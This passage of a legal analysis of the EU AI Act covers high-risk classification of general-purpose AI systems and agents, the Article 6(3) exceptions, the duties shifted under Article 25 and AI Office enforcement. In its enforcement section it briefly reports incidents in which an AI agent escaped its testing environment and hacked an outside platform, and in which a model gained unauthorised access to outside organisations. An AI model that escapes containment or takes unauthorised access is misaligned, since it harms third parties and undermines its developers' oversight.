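CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises a submission by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a civil-society group. CDT Europe points out that general-purpose AI may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider did not intend it. It reasonably wants the Commission to specify when a deployer who changes the purpose takes on the provider's duties. It also finds the draft guidance too narrow on several listed uses. For example,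 CDT Europe would include AI that gives students feedback during a course, as well as AI that grades them at the end. Each such change would lengthen the list of uses that a general-purpose provider has to exclude.

BSA similarly asks that a statement in the contract or documentation be enough to show that a system is not a safety component under the product route in Article 6(1). The Omnibus makes this harder to grant. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers health, safety or property, and the second test does not depend on what the provider wrote. A provider's written exclusion still carries some weight, because Article 6(1) covers systems *intended* to be used as safety components. A chat assistant that only answers passengers' questions in a lift would not normally qualify, because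 lawmakers excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience.

### AI agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written before the draft guidelines, sorts AI agents by what they do. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk. An agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness, and a customer-service agent becomes high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions.

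General-purpose agents do not fit such a list. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that agents are not necessarily high-risk. They consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing a purpose outside Annex III for its agent, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. If the provider's description were decisive, agents that seriously affect people could escape the Act's core obligations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt welcome paragraph 12 as "much-needed clarity" on this point.

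Gardhouse and colleagues' summary is slightly stricter than the Commission's draft. They say a bare disclaimer is not enough where the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, while the draft says it is not enough where the provider's presentation provides for or promotes those uses. The difference is large for a capable agent, because almost any honest description of what it can do shows that high-risk uses are feasible.

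Agents also make it harder to tell who chose a use. An employer might tell a general office agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might score the applicants as one step. Neither the provider nor the employer named that use, which is a problem for the view that the user's choice determines the purpose. Under paragraph 12, the classification still depends on the provider's materials, which exist before the agent does anything.

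### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system whose intended purpose falls within Annex III can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). As DLA Piper summarises the rule, the system must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment;
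- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that remains subject to meaningful human review.

The system must also not materially influence the outcome of a decision in a way that could harm people. The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work.

The Commission's examples of exempt systems include ones that classify documents or reorganise information, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. For recruitment, DLA Piper lists exempt tasks such as putting CV data into a standard format, detecting duplicates and planning interviews. A company cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a hiring process among several modest tools, because the assessment covers their combined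 effect.

These exceptions are of little use to the provider of a chatbot sold without limits. Such a chatbot can both put CVs into a standard format and rank applicants, and under paragraph 12 its intended purpose includes both. Ranking applicants on their personal qualities is almost certainly profiling. The exceptions help a provider that restricts its product within a listed area, for example by offering it to personnel departments for scheduling interviews and consistently excluding any evaluation of candidates. Such a provider must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus reduced the information it must submit.

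CDT Europe's other criticisms concern these exceptions. It wants the Commission to make clear that a system that materially influences decisions stays high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the conditions. It also objects to examples that suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class, since people tend to defer to a machine's output even when the final decision is formally theirs. Yet according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the draft's general position is that human involvement does not affect classification, because it cannot change the purpose or area for which a provider intends a system. If CDT Europe is right about the examples, the Commission needs to make them consistent with that position.

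### Application dates and existing systems

These rules do not bind providers yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including the classification rules, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and reports that only one of the standards had appeared by that update.

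Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The date that counts is that of the first unit, so a company may keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change, and the Article 5 prohibitions apply regardless.

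A popular chatbot may not keep the exemption in Article 111(2) for long, because its provider is likely to replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model that changes what the chatbot can do looks like a significant change in design. It is less clear whether a change in marketing would end the exemption. If a vendor first advertises an old chatbot to recruiters in 2028, the chatbot's intended purpose has changed but its design has not, and Article 111(2) refers only to design. The vendor could argue that the exemption still applies, though it would be strange for it to cover a use the vendor had never offered before.

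The Commission closed its consultation on the draft guidelines on 23 July 2026, a month later than planned. It intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. By early December it had apparently not done so, and the May text of paragraph 12 remained its latest published position.

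## Who bears the duties and who enforces them

The Act has a chapter of duties for general-purpose AI models and another for high-risk AI systems, but none for general-purpose AI systems. A company that sells such a system has duties under other parts of the Act, depending on whether it also supplies the model, what the system produces and which uses the company intends.

### Model rules and transparency rules

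The prohibitions in Article 5 and the duty to support AI literacy among staff apply to AI systems of every kind. Whether the other rules apply depends on the product and the company's role.

| Rules | Who must comply | What brings a product under them | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Model provider | The provider places a general-purpose AI model on the market | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50(1) and (2) | System provider | The system interacts with people, or generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 |
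| Article 50(3) and (4) | Deployer | Emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, some published texts | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules | Mainly the system provider, partly the deployer | The system meets the test in Article 6 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and give information about the model to downstream providers, the companies that build it into a system. The information must allow these companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. An employer that only subscribes to a finished chatbot is not a downstream provider, so it is not entitled to this information.

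Article 50(2) is one of the few provisions that name general-purpose AI systems. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content, "including general-purpose AI systems", must mark the output in a machine-readable way so that others can detect its origin. The mention makes little practical difference because, as Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to practice* points out, the provider of a narrow tool that only generates images has the same duty. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

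Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an AI agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot predict whom a general-purpose agent will contact, so the Commission wants them to design such agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. A provider that leaves its agent's uses open therefore has more disclosure to build in, whereas under the high-risk rules it can argue that open-ended uses are not intended ones.

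Article 50 does not apply to models. A company that supplies both the model and the system may still build the marking that Article 50 requires into the model. The Commission encourages other model providers to do the same because it makes compliance easier for companies that build systems on their models.

Under Recital 97, a provider that integrates its own model into a system on the market has also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, uses OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. OpenAI provides both the GPT model and the ChatGPT system, so it has model duties under Article 53 and system duties under Article 50, and would also have the high-risk duties if ChatGPT met the test in Article 6. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's model, so for that product Microsoft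 has the system duties and should receive information about the model from OpenAI. A company that substantially fine-tunes another company's model may become a model provider itself.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company in certain cases. The European Commission's *Article 25* web page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 1(c), anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as its provider, and the rule expressly extends to general-purpose AI systems. This applies only if the system was already on the market or in service and was not high-risk before.

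Suppose a logistics company subscribes to a chatbot whose vendor rules out its use for hiring in all its materials. Under paragraph 12 of the draft high-risk guidelines, the possibility of using the chatbot for hiring then does not make it high-risk. But the company's personnel department writes standing instructions for scoring job applicants, connects the chatbot to the applications inbox and invites only the ten highest-ranked applicants to interview.

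It is not obvious that the employer has modified the chatbot's *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines by reference to the vendor's own materials, because the employer has not changed those materials. It could argue that it merely misused the product. But Article 25(1) expressly covers deployers, who rarely write sales material for the systems they use, so paragraph 1(c) would hardly ever apply to them if a new use were not enough. Schnurr thinks that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk area "would likely qualify" as a modification. That seems right for a standing process like this one, but it is much less clear for a recruiter who once asks the chatbot to compare two CVs. The Act does not draw a line between misusing a system and modifying its purpose.

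The company, rather than the recruiter, would become the provider. In its July guidelines, the European Commission treats employees who follow their employer's instructions as part of the deployer. It also describes a deployer as someone who takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and how to use it. An employer whose recruiter ignored an internal ban might therefore argue that it never made that decision.

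As a provider, the logistics company must meet the requirements for high-risk systems and have a quality management system. It must also assess the tool's conformity, affix the CE marking and register the tool in the EU database. For recruitment tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The company is also a deployer, so it must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, but they still need the information to complete it. The logistics company did not train the model, and it does not know what data went into it or how its developer tested it.

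### The vendor's duty to help, and the way out of it

Article 25(2) is meant to solve this problem. Once a customer has become the provider, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the customer. Lawmakers spelled out in the Digital Omnibus what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
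- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The vendor may still protect its trade secrets. In the same amendment, the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

But the duty to help does not apply if the vendor "has clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The logistics company's vendor has very probably done this by excluding hiring in all its materials. That exclusion keeps the chatbot outside the high-risk rules as far as hiring is concerned, and it also frees the vendor from helping a customer that uses the chatbot for hiring anyway. The employer then has all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them.

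Recital 85 does not change this result. Under the recital, providers of general-purpose AI systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems so that companies along the value chain share responsibility fairly. But this applies "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation", and Article 25(2) provides otherwise.

The exception is also loosely drafted. It sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence under which the vendor stops being the provider. Read literally, it would leave a vendor that had excluded high-risk uses as a provider of the employer's tool, but not a vendor that had excluded nothing. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted that, and the end of the exception refers only to cooperation and documentation, so it probably removes only the duty to help.

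The employer might instead rely on Article 25(4), under which the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or component "used or integrated" in it must agree in writing on the necessary information and assistance. Article 25(4) has no exception for vendors that exclude high-risk uses. Whether it applies depends on how one describes the logistics company's tool. If the tool is a new system that combines the chatbot with instructions and an inbox, the chatbot is a component and Article 25(4) covers its vendor. But if the tool is the chatbot put to a new use, the vendor has supplied the high-risk system itself rather than something used in it. A vendor would also object that Article 25(4) should not restore a duty that Article 25(2) removes.

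Schnurr sides with the vendor and proposes letting suppliers exclude high-risk uses under Article 25(4) as well, unless their own marketing or other circumstances show that they accepted such a use. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning the high-risk system. He worries that high-risk requirements could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services, such as a search engine that an AI agent calls while running. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series supported by Apple and Microsoft, among others, though he alone is responsible for its content. His argument is convincing for the search engine, whose operator may not know that the agent exists, but weaker for a chatbot vendor that takes the employer's subscription fee and can foresee what some employers will do with the product.

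Even a cooperative vendor may know little about the training data if it built its chatbot on another company's model. Article 25(4) refers only to agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, and the logistics company may have no contact with the model's developer. Schnurr suggests passing information along the existing contracts, from the model developer to the vendor and from the vendor to the employer. This is practical, but each company would have to secure the information in its own contracts, and a vendor that refuses to help would keep it from reaching the employer.

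The exception in Article 25(2) has a reasonable justification. A vendor may have excluded hiring because it thinks its chatbot ranks people badly, and requiring the vendor to support that use would be odd. An employer that wants a ranking tool can buy one from a vendor that offers it for recruitment and bears the provider's duties. This arrangement works well for an employer that knows the rules, but badly for a small firm whose staff gradually come to rely on a chatbot for shortlisting and which learns only from an inspector that it has become a provider.

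None of this applies if the chatbot was high-risk from the start, because Article 25(1)(c) covers only a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If the vendor had advertised the chatbot for any task at work, without limits, it would be high-risk under paragraph 12. The vendor would then have the provider's duties, and the logistics company would be only a deployer unless the company put its own name on the system or substantially modified it. The logistics company's legal position thus depends on how the vendor advertises the chatbot, even if the company uses it in the same way.

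The word "classified" is best read here as meaning classified under Article 6, whatever the vendor believes. Otherwise, a vendor that sells its chatbot without limits and has never treated it as high-risk might claim that the system has "not been classified", and so pass its duties to customers by getting its own classification wrong. Lawmakers also use the word in the Article 6 sense in the Act's application dates.

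Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so it will not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The Commission announced guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain a year ago, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The guidelines could usefully explain when a new use counts as a modified purpose, and whether an exclusion under Article 25(2) also has an effect under Article 25(4).

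### Which authority supervises whom

The AI Act leaves most supervision of AI systems to national market surveillance authorities. The main exception is Article 75 (amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* web page). The AI Office, which is legally part of the Commission, has exclusive competence over AI systems based on general-purpose AI models if the same provider developed both the model and the system. Since the Omnibus, this also applies if two companies in the same corporate group developed them.

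National authorities keep four kinds of system even then:

- systems related to the regulated products in Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office also has exclusive authority over AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. The risk assessments and audits under that law come first, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

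Article 75 covers systems "based on" general-purpose AI models, a wider class than the general-purpose AI systems of Article 3(66). But many general-purpose AI systems fall outside Article 75 because their providers use another company's model.

| System | General-purpose AI system? | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from the company that developed its model | Yes | AI Office |
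| CV-screening tool from the company that developed its general-purpose model | No | AI Office |
| Chatbot built on an unrelated company's model | Yes | National authority |
| The same chatbot as part of a very large online platform | Yes | AI Office |
| Safety component for a power grid, from the company that developed its general-purpose model | No | National authority |

The AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. National authorities therefore supervise an ordinary employer that uses ChatGPT, while the AI Office supervises OpenAI for the same product. In its answers on *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission calls the AI Office's role in enforcing that article "limited". The role is limited in the number of companies it covers, but those companies include the makers of some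 of the most widely used assistants.

The logistics company is a harder case once it counts as a provider. Lawmakers probably did not intend the AI Office to supervise its hiring tool, even if its vendor developed both the model and the chatbot, though a literal reading might suggest that. In a recital to the Omnibus, lawmakers explain that deployers outside the provider's group should remain under national supervision, and the logistics company developed neither the model nor the chatbot.

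On that reading, the AI Office and the national authority may both have to decide whether the vendor's chatbot was high-risk from the start. The national authority needs the answer to know whether the employer is a deployer or a provider. If the two authorities disagree, either both companies or neither could end up with the provider's duties. Article 75 requires them to cooperate but does not specify whose view prevails.

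It does give national authorities some ways to involve the AI Office. An authority with good reason to suspect a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must reply within four months whether it will act. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This could help an authority investigating the logistics company, but not the company itself.

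For systems, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some additional ones, set out in new Articles 75a to 75d. It can demand information, inspect business premises, order a company to give access to its system and have a system withdrawn from the market. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any provision that applies to the company, and more for prohibited practices. Companies that do not comply with its orders also face penalty payments for each day of delay.

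### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's separate powers over *models* took effect on 2 August 2026, and its known activity so far concerns models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the Office made its first formal requests for information, addressed to companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. A chatbot vendor can use the downstream provider channel to report a model developer that withholds the information required by Article 53.

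In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, the requests followed two incidents in the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were among those of 24 August.

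Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One possible objection to coverage is that the Act excludes the testing of models and systems before they reach the market, although this exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a real company does not clearly fall under either kind of testing.

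No investigation or decision under Article 75 appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is not yet known how the AI Office will treat a general-purpose AI system as a system. The office also has limited capacity, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

National authorities, which will supervise most employers, started late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). National authorities must use these contact points to ask the AI Office to examine a company, so a member state without one would struggle to refer a chatbot vendor to the Office. The delay matters less for now to employers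 that rank applicants with a chatbot, because the high-risk rules do not bind them yet.
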